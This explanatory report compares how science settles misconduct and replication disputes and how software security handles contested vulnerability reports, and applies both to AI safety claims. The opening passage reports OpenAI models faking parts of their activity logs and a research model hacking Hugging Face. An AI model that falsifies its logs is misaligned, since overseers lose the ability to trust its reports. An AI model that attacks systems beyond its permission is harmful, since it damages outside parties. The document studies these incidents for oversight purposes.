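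The case for reporting became stronger after the hearing. In late August, two non-profits that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, METR and Redwood Research, reported that the models had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. Evidence like the faked logs can take weeks to find, but a developer needs it to know whether it has to report an incident. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a simple notice first and the details later.

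OpenAI also set limits on the outside investigation. It covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response, which an outsider would most need to examine to find out whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

### What the states, Congress and OpenAI did next

On 3 August, without waiting for action under SB 53, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter in which 15 state attorneys general suggested that the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told it to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them safely. OpenAI uses these tests to find out whether a model is High or Critical, so stopping them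 for long would make that harder to determine.

Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena around the end of September, as the California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The suit is about cybersecurity incidents, so it may never settle what OpenAI was required to do in February, but the accusation of deception could bring the framework's wording before a judge.

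In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the intrusion as an example of the danger. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill requires reports only of incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". A developer could therefore argue that a repeat of the incident was exempt.

OpenAI asked California on 21 August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, although it had not supported the bill before Newsom signed it. It wanted developers to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the added costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though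 he thought the safeguards might also be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar point about costs a year earlier, when arguing for fewer state rules.

None of these proposals would let an outsider rule on a model's rating. OpenAI also said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. In the revision, it could state whether the misalignment safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, whether they cover internal tests as well as everyday use by staff, and what the company must assume about autonomy until it can measure it reliably.

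## How science handles accusations of misconduct and failed replications

OpenAI wrote its safety framework, interpreted it, and judged its own compliance. American universities similarly investigate fraud accusations against their own researchers, but they have to follow federal rules on evidence, deadlines and conflicts of interest, and a federal office reviews the outcome. These rules are for judging how a researcher behaved. Scientists use other methods to find out whether a disputed result is true, and some of those methods are closer to what AI disputes need.

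### The federal procedure

The US rules on research misconduct (42 CFR Part 93) cover research funded by the Public Health Service, the part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHS last revised them in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which took effect in January 2025. Misconduct means fabrication (making up results), falsification (manipulating or omitting data so that the record is inaccurate) or plagiarism. Honest error and differences of opinion do not count, and the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees the process, has published a separate *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025).

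Under eCFR's *Subpart A—General*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, a finding of misconduct requires that the researcher departed significantly from the accepted practices of the field and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The university or HHS must prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that misconduct is more likely than not.

| Stage | Who decides | Question | Time limit |
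|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | University official | Do the rules cover the allegation, and is it credible and specific? | "Promptly" |
| Inquiry | University official or committee | Might the allegation have substance? | 90 days |
| Investigation | University committee, then a senior official | Did the researcher commit misconduct? | 180 days |
| Federal oversight | Office of Research Integrity (ORI) | Was the investigation sound, and should ORI make its own finding? | None stated |
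| Appeal | Administrative law judge, then the Assistant Secretary for Health | Was ORI's finding reasonable and free of material error? | 60 days after the last submission |

eCFR's *Subpart C—Responsibilities of Institutions* requires the university to secure the research records, if possible before or at the moment it tells the researcher about the accusation. Nobody can make a finding of misconduct at the inquiry stage. During the investigation, the accused researcher receives the draft report and the evidence behind it, and has 30 days to comment. The university also has up to 30 days to start the investigation after the inquiry, so one that uses all the time allowed takes about 300 days before ORI begins its review. It can get extensions.

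ORI can then send the record back for more work, close the case, settle it, or make its own finding. Under eCFR's *Subpart D—Responsibilities of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, penalties range from a reprimand to termination of a grant.

Until the university makes its final decision, only people who need to know may learn the names of the accuser, the accused and the witnesses. The university can still warn readers that published data may be unreliable. It must take reasonable steps to protect accusers and witnesses from retaliation, and must keep people with unresolved personal, professional or financial conflicts off the case. That last requirement covers individuals, but the university has its own conflict of interest, because a finding of misconduct is embarrassing and HHS may try to recover the grant money. ORI can respond to an allegation directly at any stage, and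 can have HHS take over if a university breaks the rules.

### Ten years of argument over one paper

In April 1986 the journal *Cell* published a paper by the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and four others. They reported that inserting an antibody gene into mice changed which antibodies the mice made from their own genes. Margot O'Toole, a junior researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, had trouble repeating some of the work and then found 17 pages of laboratory records that seemed to contradict the paper.

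O'Toole at first alleged error, not fraud. Scientists at MIT, where Imanishi-Kari worked, and at Tufts University, which was about to hire her, looked into the complaint and found no misconduct. An NIH panel found significant errors in 1989 but again no misconduct. By then a congressional committee had taken an interest, and the Secret Service examined the notebooks for it. Baltimore and three other authors retracted the paper in 1991, after the leak of a draft federal report that accused Imanishi-Kari of fabrication. According to HHS's *Departmental Appeals Board Rules on Misconduct Case* (1996), ORI charged her in October 1994 with deliberately falsifying and fabricating data and recommended barring her from federal funding for ten years.

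Imanishi-Kari appealed to a panel of two HHS appeals officials and an independent scientist, which cleared her of all 19 counts in June 1996. The Departmental Appeals Board's decision, *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996), concluded that ORI had not proved its charges by a preponderance of the evidence. The panel found much of ORI's evidence irrelevant, inconsistent, uncorroborated or dependent on unwarranted assumptions. Ehrlich criticised the result in a letter, *Imanishi-Kari's Appeal*.

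The Secret Service had compared the ink and paper of counter print-outs in Imanishi-Kari's notebooks with those in her colleagues' notebooks, and inferred that some of hers were older than the experiments they supposedly recorded. The panel did not accept that such comparisons could date the print-outs reliably. ORI also argued that the uneven final digits of her handwritten counts were suspicious, because people who invent numbers tend to favour some final digits over others. But careless rounding can also produce uneven digits, so the test depended on how an honest but untidy scientist would have written the numbers down. The panel also saw little motive for fabrication, because some of the supposedly invented data did not help the paper.

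Tufts then promoted her to associate professor. Goodman reported in *Multiple Investigations* that participants and observers wanted the system overhauled. One later change might have hurt her had it applied to her case. Appeal panels at that time decided the facts afresh, according to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI). Under eCFR's *Subpart E—Opportunity To Contest ORI Findings of Research Misconduct*, a judge now reviews only the existing record, and neither side has a right to add evidence or demand documents. Accused researchers can submit information to ORI before the record closes, but they can no longer have their own experts testify before the judge. The Assistant Secretary for Health, whose office includes ORI, makes the final decision.

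### Identical curves in Schön's papers

The inquiry into Jan Hendrik Schön took four months. Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, had reported a series of breakthroughs in superconductivity and molecular electronics. Other laboratories had struggled to reproduce them but could not tell whether his results were false or their own technique had fallen short of his. Bell Labs managers had learned of problems in autumn 2001 and attributed them to sloppiness, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct*. Physicists began to suspect fraud when they noticed similar graphs in papers about different experiments, as Durrani recounts in *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct* (2002).

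*Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) examines 24 allegations about Schön's work. Schön had deleted almost all his raw data, reportedly because his computer lacked memory, and no working devices survived. But electronic drafts of his papers still contained the numbers behind the graphs, so the committee could compare the data across papers. It found identical curves, or parts of curves, presented as data from different materials, and smooth mathematical functions presented as measurements.

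Matching curves are much stronger evidence than uneven digits. If random noise could give each point on a graph any of ten values with equal probability, two separate measurements would have the same noise at 20 points in a row with a probability of 10^−20. The committee could tell that the same data could not have come from two experiments, even without a theory of how Schön kept his notes.

The committee investigating Jan Hendrik Schön found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations, and Bell Labs fired him the same day the findings became public. Six other allegations were troubling but lacked compelling evidence. Two of the five committee members came from Bell Labs or a company that its owner had spun off. The chairman, Malcolm Beasley, defended their inclusion in Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct*, saying they helped the others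 understand the institution. Their ties probably did little harm here, since anyone could check the matching graphs in Schön's papers.

Neither case settled whether the scientific claims were true. Beasley and colleagues wrote that they could not directly confirm or refute Schön's claims. A dishonest researcher might describe a real effect by luck. The appeal panel cleared Imanishi-Kari of misconduct but still found her paper full of errors. Similarly, if Anthropic's staff honestly estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign, they committed no misconduct, but the estimate could still be wrong.

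### Panels and visitors who tested the result itself

In March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode and said the cell gave off more heat than chemical reactions could produce. A few laboratories reported similar results, but many others found nothing. The US Department of Energy appointed a panel of about twenty scientists, some of whom visited laboratories that had tried the experiment.

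The panel could check the claim without resolving every argument about heat, because fusion should leave other traces. When two deuterium nuclei fuse in the ordinary way, they release about 3.65 million electronvolts on average, and about half of the reactions emit a neutron. One watt of heat would therefore need:

1 / (3.65 × 10^6 × 1.6 × 10^−19) ≈ 1.7 × 10^12 reactions per second

That is nearly a trillion neutrons per second, enough to kill people working nearby. Experimenters had detected a tiny fraction of that number or none. Supporters replied that this might be a new kind of fusion that emits few neutrons, but they had to explain why established nuclear physics didn't apply as well as why replications had failed.

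In November 1989 the panel reported that the evidence for cold fusion, a claimed new nuclear process, was not persuasive. It opposed a special research programme but supported modest funding for well-designed experiments. It acknowledged that even one brief, valid episode of cold fusion would be revolutionary. The panel had not proved cold fusion impossible, but it didn't have to, because the people asking for money had the burden of proof. A second government review in 2004 reached much the same conclusion.

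Some AI claims should leave evidence too. For example, if a model has found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, there should eventually be thousands of fixes that credit the discoveries. Their absence would be evidence against the claim, but this check takes months because disclosure is delayed.

In 1988, investigators tested a disputed biology experiment more directly. Jacques Benveniste's laboratory near Paris had reported that an antibody still affected human blood cells after being diluted so much that probably none of its molecules remained. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, agreed to publish the paper on condition that he could bring investigators to the laboratory. He arrived in July with James Randi, a magician who exposed frauds, and Walter Stewart, an NIH scientist who was also pursuing the case against Imanishi-Kari's paper.

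The visitors spent a week watching Benveniste's staff repeat the experiment. The effect appeared in ordinary runs, when the staff knew which tubes had contained the antibody. The visitors then labelled the tubes with a secret code, sealed the key in an envelope and taped it to the ceiling. The effect disappeared in three blinded runs. The visitors also reported that a company selling homeopathic remedies, which rely on extreme dilution, paid two of the paper's authors.

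Benveniste protested that the visitors had behaved like inquisitors, that none was an expert in his field, and that a few runs could not overturn years of work. He was right that three failures could not show that the effect never occurs. But the same people had used the same methods in the same week for both the open and blinded runs, so the difference between them was good evidence that their expectations had produced the result. The visit also depended on Maddox's ability to withhold publication, whereas an AI company can announce a capability on its own website without an editor's approval.

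### Kantrowitz's science court

The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz worried that the government's scientific advisers mixed their scientific judgements with their political preferences. In 1967 he proposed a separate institution to rule on the facts, and in 1976 a presidential advisory task force developed the idea into a plan for a "science court". Advocates for each side would present evidence and cross-examine each other. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the dispute. They would publish what the evidence established and what remained uncertain, and elected officials would decide what to do.

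Critics doubted that anyone could cleanly separate facts from values, since choosing the questions and deciding how much evidence is enough both involve values. They also objected that cross-examination rewards skilful advocates and hardens positions, and that an official ruling might discourage further research while the evidence was still weak. The government never established the court. When Minnesota's governor proposed one for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, the farmers who opposed the line did not want to limit the argument to scientific questions, and the plan failed.

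For AI, the objection about values is strongest in disputes about thresholds. A science court could determine whether a particular checkpoint completed a practice network in six of ten attempts, but it would struggle to rule on whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target under OpenAI's framework, which doesn't define the word. The objection about premature rulings is also serious, because a finding that a model lacks a skill can become outdated when someone builds a better scaffold.

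### Rival theorists design a test together

In an adversarial collaboration, a method that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, people who disagree design an experiment together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. The largest recent example, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), tested two theories with their leading proponents involved. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself as a whole, and that it arises mainly at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this.

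The experimenters showed 256 people clear images of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They measured brain activity with three techniques, including electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients, so that neither side could blame a failure on one instrument. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised for as long as the image was visible. Workspace theory predicted a short burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the image appeared and another when it vanished.

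The two sides registered these predictions and the pass marks in advance. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan two years before the final paper. Neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. For two of the three techniques, they used a third of the data to refine their methods and tested the predictions on the rest.

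Both theories failed on important points. Activity at the back of the brain tracked how long the image lasted, as integrated information theory predicted, but the lasting synchronisation it also predicted did not appear. Workspace theory required a prefrontal burst when the image ended, and this was missing too. The second failure is harder to excuse, because the instruments had picked up a strong prefrontal response when the same images appeared and so could have detected another one. The synchronisation test needed electrodes in the early visual areas, but only 12 were implanted there, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

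Ferrante and colleagues declined to pick a winner and let each side publish its interpretation beside theirs. Theorists could still keep a theory's core and change only where in the brain they think it operates. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the results reveal more about the limits of the measurements than about the theories. The experiment didn't end the dispute, but each side now has specific failures to explain.

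The project took seven years from its first meeting to publication, according to ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, partly because the pandemic closed laboratories. A similar test of AI hacking ability could take only weeks, since nobody would have to recruit patients. Anthropic and AISLE, for instance, could have agreed on the code, the budget and the winning margin before running their systems. But this works only if both sides are willing to state in advance what result would count against them.

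### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

Ordinary scientific criticism discredited one claim about AI hazards without any formal process. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), a working paper from a research group at MIT's Sloan business school, claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files or steal data and demand payment. The trade press repeated the figure. For example, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) reported that AI had powered 80.83% of the attacks in the study.

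The paper labelled certain criminal groups as AI users and counted all of their attacks, 2,272 of 2,811, rather than only the attacks that used AI. If a gang had once used a chatbot to write a phishing email, all its attacks would be in the total. The paper also cited WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks, though neither used AI.

Anyone can find another problem with the percentage by adding up the figures in the paper's own tables. The 2,811 "total recorded" attacks equal the 2024 total for just ten groups in a later table, and the 2,272 equal the total for eight of those ten. So 80.83% appears to be eight groups' share of the attacks by ten selected groups, not a share of all ransomware attacks. The later table lists all ten groups as associated with AI, which would make the percentage 100%.

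Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells AI-based security products, and one of them was its co-founder. The title page listed their jobs, but the paper had no conflict-of-interest statement. It recommended using AI to assess security risks and cited a Safe Security blog post about the company's approach. Kevin Beaumont, a researcher who had also criticised Anthropic's espionage report, wrote that the lead author, Michael Siegel, and other MIT academics sat on the company's advisory board, which the paper did not disclose.

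Beaumont and another well-known researcher, Marcus Hutchins, ridiculed the paper, and MIT Sloan withdrew it in late 2025, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that the school gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. The critics could respond quickly because the flaws were visible in the paper and they didn't have to prove that anyone had acted dishonestly. A misconduct inquiry might have found only a bad definition and careless arithmetic.

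The withdrawal did not establish how much ransomware involved AI. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont as saying that companies responding to attacks still saw attackers usually getting in through stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". That was his view of 2025. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it investigated had begun to use AI agents, so the old criticism is a poor guide to current attacks.

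### What AI disputes can borrow

The duty to secure records early would help in almost every AI dispute. Once someone makes a credible allegation, an outside body could copy the prompts, logs, test results and exact model version before the developer can change or lose them. Universities must keep the records from a misconduct case for at least seven years after it ends. They can also treat it as evidence of misconduct if a researcher destroys records after learning of an accusation, or claims to have records but refuses to hand them over.

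Separate stages would let investigators handle weak accusations with little effort. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI would have passed the first assessment because it named a model, a rule and a missing safeguard, while a remark that a report "smells like bullshit" would not. A university cannot find misconduct at the inquiry stage, so opening an inquiry is not a verdict. The same rule would reduce the damage to an AI company that turned out to have done nothing wrong.

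The Imanishi-Kari case is a strong argument for appeals in which new people hear the evidence again. But it would be dangerous to copy the misconduct rule that ORI's findings have no effect while the researcher appeals to the judge. Under such a rule, a developer could keep selling a model throughout its appeal, even after an investigator found that the model had a dangerous capability. Any restrictions would have to stay in force until the appeal was decided.

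The misconduct process is far too slow for disputes over AI models. A university can spend 90 days deciding whether to begin an investigation, while Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 about two months after announcing Mythos Preview. Much of the process is spent establishing what a researcher knew or intended, which takes interviews and legal care. An investigator who only needs to know what a model can do could skip that part and start testing.

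Self-investigation is an even worse fit for AI companies. A university can usually find professors in another department with no stake in the case, whereas many employees of an AI company own shares in it. ORI also oversees the university's investigation and can demand the record and reach a different conclusion. Without such an office, an AI developer investigating itself can close the case whenever it likes.

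## How software security settles disputed vulnerability reports

When an outside researcher reports a flaw in a company's software, the company has to judge a complaint about its own product. But the researcher can often build a working attack and give it to anyone who doubts the claim. Companies and researchers have developed customs for who sees that proof first, and a public numbering system that records disagreements they can't resolve.

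### From private report to publication

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the supplier time to fix it before anyone publishes. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with US, British, Dutch and Japanese partners, describes the usual steps. The researcher sends a summary and perhaps a proof of concept, a program or set of instructions that triggers the flaw. The supplier acknowledges the report within a set time, such as two or three business days, then tries to reproduce the problem and judges how dangerous it is. It writes a fix and lets the researcher check it. The two sides then agree on a date and publish the affected versions, the cause and the remedy, with credit for the researcher.

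A deadline stops the supplier from leaving the report unaddressed. CISA recommends that suppliers announce a time frame in advance and adjust it with the researcher if a fix needs longer. Keeping a flaw secret for longer isn't necessarily safer, because criminals may find it themselves, and a leak becomes more likely as more people learn of it. CISA also tells suppliers to avoid blanket confidentiality agreements and "silent fixes", in which the supplier repairs a flaw without telling customers why they should update.

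If a supplier doesn't answer, the researcher can turn to a neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify the report, decide whether to take the case, and contact the supplier. They plan to publish 45 days after first trying to contact the supplier, unless they agree on another date with the researcher, so a supplier can't delay publication by ignoring the message. CERT/CC turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy.

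The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also sets deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn the authorities about a flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. They must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy.

### Who decides that a bug is a vulnerability

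Most flaws that become public through this process get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, so that people can tell they are discussing the same flaw. In August 2025, 469 organisations could assign identifiers, each within a defined scope, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2025). Many are software suppliers that assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. Bodies called Roots supervise these organisations. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains the system with US government funding, heads one hierarchy of Roots, and CISA heads another.

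The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give a supplier that is a numbering authority the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and the supplier declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, tell another organisation to assign the identifier. An identifier doesn't mean that a flaw is serious, and an authority that can't reach a clear decision after an honest effort should assign one anyway so that people can refer to the problem.

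Anyone may dispute a decision to list a flaw, a refusal to list it, or the wording of a record. The two sides should first try to settle the dispute themselves. If they can't, it can go to a Root and then to the head of that Root's hierarchy. For example, Red Hat, a software company that acts as a Root, directs people who reject its rulings to MITRE. The CVE Program rewrote its dispute policy in July 2025, after users complained that the process was a "black box".

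If the disagreement persists, the record can stay public with an explanation and a "disputed" tag, which doesn't favor either side. Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted these cases in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). Of about 40,000 records numbered for 2025, 120 were still disputed in early January 2026, and the program had withdrawn another 18 after a dispute. Withdrawals made up about 13% of these 138 cases, compared with 44% (82 of 187) for 2024. Beardsley suggested that disputes might be rare because most records are sound, or because disputing one is too much trouble.

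Some CVE Board members have suggested that a group with several perspectives should make final rulings on records that would otherwise stay disputed permanently. Others thought that users of the records learn more from seeing both positions.

### Two disputes at curl

The developers of curl, the program in which Mythos Preview found one accepted vulnerability, have been through this process twice. The first case began in July 2019, when a user reported that curl miscalculated very long waiting times. One of its options takes a number of seconds and multiplies it by 1,000 to get milliseconds. Computers store such numbers in a fixed amount of space, and a number that is too large can wrap around like an old car's odometer. If someone asks curl to wait 18,446,744,073,709,552 seconds, or about 585 million years, the wait becomes:

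18,446,744,073,709,552 × 1,000 − 2^64 = 384 milliseconds

Daniel Stenberg's team classed this as an ordinary bug and fixed it within two days. In *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023), he recounts that somebody anonymously obtained an identifier for the old bug in August 2023. The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs and many other sites copy, then rated it 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

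Stenberg asked MITRE to withdraw the record. MITRE refused, and curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023) reproduces its reasons. MITRE considered the overflow a weakness that could overload a server (denial of service), because curl might retry far more often than the user had asked. It tagged the record as disputed and added both views. In a follow-up post, Stenberg replied that a few rapid transfers don't overload anything, since a browser makes several whenever someone visits a website. He also doubted that anyone would enter such a number except to trigger the bug.

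The database's staff told Stenberg that their policy is to assume the worst case when information is missing. They then read what people had since written about the bug, including on Reddit, and cut the score to 3.3. Assuming the worst protects users from a danger that nobody has analysed yet, but it creates needless work if the first guess spreads faster than the correction. Stenberg estimates that curl's code library is installed about 30 billion times, and security teams around the world check their systems whenever a new identifier is issued.

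Curl became a numbering authority partly to prevent a repeat. Stenberg describes its first dispute in that role in *a CVE dispute*. Curl could wrongly accept a certificate, which a website uses to prove its identity, for a web address that began with a dot. The internet's normal naming system doesn't allow such addresses, so an attack would need several unlikely conditions. Curl's team fixed the bug in December 2025 but didn't assign it an identifier. The person who reported it appealed to MITRE, which contacted curl on 10 February 2026, asked for the team's reasons again in May and June, and upheld curl's decision on 24 June.

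In both cases, the two sides largely agreed about what the code did but disagreed about whether it mattered. Stenberg failed to get an existing record removed in 2023, and the reporter failed to get a refusal overturned in 2026, so the first decision stood both times. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest why curl wanted the right to decide first.

A supplier with that right can also understate a flaw. In June 2026 the software company Citrix disclosed a flaw that it said could cause erratic behaviour and denial of service. On 14 August the security firm watchTowr published a working attack that took control of affected systems without a password. *Policy Pulse* reports that attackers were planting hidden access tools on such systems, and that CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with the flaw. watchTowr's attack showed that Citrix's description was wrong, without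 anyone having to investigate the company's motives.

### MedSec, Muddy Waters and St. Jude

Coordinated disclosure works best when the researcher wants the supplier to fix the flaw. In 2016 the security company MedSec arranged to profit if its findings about pacemakers and other implanted heart devices lowered the share price of their maker, St. Jude Medical. It took the findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling, or betting that a share price will fall. Muddy Waters agreed to pay MedSec a licensing fee and a percentage of any profit from the bet, the Lincoln Daily News (2016) reported.

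On 25 August, the two firms published allegations that attackers could make the devices pace too fast or drain their batteries. *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* (Pressman, 2016) reports that St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day. The company denied the allegations. Its chief technology officer, Phil Ebeling, said that a video supposedly showing a malfunction "clearly shows a security feature, not a flaw", NetSec.news reported.

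Within a week, researchers at the University of Michigan challenged the evidence. The university's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016) says they reproduced the error messages in the Muddy Waters report but came to a very different conclusion. Kevin Fu, one of the researchers, said the messages appeared because the device was not connected the way it would be in a patient. He compared the report's claim to blaming hackers for a computer problem when someone had forgotten to plug in the keyboard.

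The researchers had shown only that the screenshot did not support the allegation, but headlines about a "flawed" report could easily have given the impression that the devices were safe. One of the researchers, Denis Foo Kune, said that there "still could be security problems", according to Secure Medicine (2016). Muddy Waters had withheld the details of the attacks to avoid helping hackers, but this also prevented outsiders from repeating the attacks.

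St. Jude sued Muddy Waters and MedSec for defamation in September. The defendants hired another security firm, Bishop Fox, whose testers attacked the devices and reported in October that the allegations were largely accurate. Bishop Fox was working for one side, so its report did not end the dispute. In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, confirmed that an intruder could reach the implants through a transmitter that patients kept at home, then drain the battery or cause incorrect pacing or shocks.

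The FDA knew of no patients harmed by such an attack and judged that the devices' benefits outweighed the risk. St. Jude, which the healthcare company Abbott had just bought, released a software update for the transmitter. In August 2017 the FDA approved another update, for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States.

MedSec was therefore right that the devices had dangerous flaws, although the screenshot did not prove it, as the Michigan researchers had said. The FDA confirmed the flaws more than four months after the allegations. Until then, patients had heard claims that their implants were unsafe but had no fix. If MedSec had gone to the FDA or a coordinator first, a fix might have been ready when patients heard about the flaws.

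### CTS Labs and AMD

In March 2018 CTS Labs, a little-known security company, told the chipmaker AMD that it had found 13 flaws in AMD's processors, and announced them publicly about a day later. CTS Labs warned in a disclaimer on its website that it might have "an economic interest in the performance of the securities" of companies it reported on, according to Security Boulevard's *Security Firm Claims AMD Chips Have Critical Vulnerabilities* (2018). Another firm, Viceroy Research, had bet against AMD's shares and said it had received CTS Labs' report from an anonymous source, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's supposed chip security flaws are being called into question*. CTS Labs did not say in its disclaimer whether it had made such a bet itself.

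CTS Labs kept the technical details from the public, so many people doubted its claims at first. But it had already paid Trail of Bits, a respected security company, to check the findings and had given it the full code. Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) confirmed that the attacks worked on the hardware the company had tested. Trail of Bits also said it had advised CTS Labs to disclose the flaws through a coordinator and had taken no part in the release.

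Trail of Bits had a financial conflict of interest because CTS Labs was its client. However, AMD could have exposed a false confirmation within days by running the same code, and Trail of Bits published advice that made its client look bad. Other researchers soon confirmed the flaws. About a week after the announcement, AMD accepted that the flaws existed, according to KitGuru's *AMD responds with its own technical assessment of CTS Labs' research*.

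The dispute was then about how severe the flaws were. An attacker needed administrator access, meaning full control of the operating system, to exploit any of them. AMD argued that someone with that access could already do a lot of damage in other ways, according to ADMIN Magazine's *News for Admins*. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, mocked the announcement for the same reason. Trail of Bits saw no immediate risk for most users, because even with the full details, attackers would need to do a lot of work to build tools.

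CTS Labs accused AMD of playing down the danger. In *CTS-Labs Response to AMD's Initial Assessment of Vulnerabilities*, it argued that the flaws could help an attacker spread from one computer to a whole network. It also predicted that some fixes would take months, while AMD expected weeks. Both companies knew the attack code worked, but they disagreed about how much the flaws added to what an administrator could already do, so running the code again could not settle the dispute. Researchers use uplift studies to answer the same question about AI models.

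In both cases critics had good reason to object to how the finders behaved. Giving AMD a day's notice exposed its customers to some risk for no obvious benefit, and MedSec profited from a report that frightened heart patients. But whatever people thought of the finders, they could test the products to see whether the flaws were real. The finders' financial interest was a good reason to demand that test before believing the claims, but a poor reason to dismiss them.

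### Flaw reports for AI

Several groups have proposed a similar system for AI. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that outsiders who find a serious problem in an AI model often don't know whom to tell or whether the developer might sue them. It proposes a standard report form for recording which version failed, what happened and how to reproduce it. It also proposes that developers accept reports of many kinds of problems, not only security flaws, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith. A coordination centre would pass reports on to every company affected, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

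*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) made an earlier proposal, for reporting dangerous capabilities rather than flaws. It proposed that anyone who found such a capability should report it to a clearing house in the US government, which would alert the agencies best placed to prepare a defence. President Biden had already introduced part of this reporting in 2023 with an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

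By late 2026 governments and companies had adopted parts of these ideas. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, which gives one state government some early warning. The law also requires the state to let the public report critical safety incidents, but that channel is not meant for dangerous capabilities that outsiders find through testing. No AI coordination centre appears to play a role like CERT/CC's in software.

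Companies have also paid outsiders to look for problems. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first selected tester to find one prompt that defeated a model's biological safeguards on ten questions. Testers had to sign confidentiality agreements, which make sense for the dangerous answers but also stop a tester from telling the public that OpenAI has ignored a finding.

The CVE system covers some AI problems. Its rules forbid numbering authorities from deciding whether to list a flaw based only on the type of technology, and a CVE Board (2025) working group has been drafting a guide to AI cases. A flaw that lets an attacker make an AI agent leak a user's data clearly fits the definition of a vulnerability. Jailbreaks are harder to classify, because the rules generally exclude ways around defences that are "inherently imperfect", as most AI safeguards are. A dangerous capability on its own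 doesn't fit the definition, because a model that gives excellent advice about viruses has no broken part. The rules also advise against listing flaws in products that were never publicly available, such as the research model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face.

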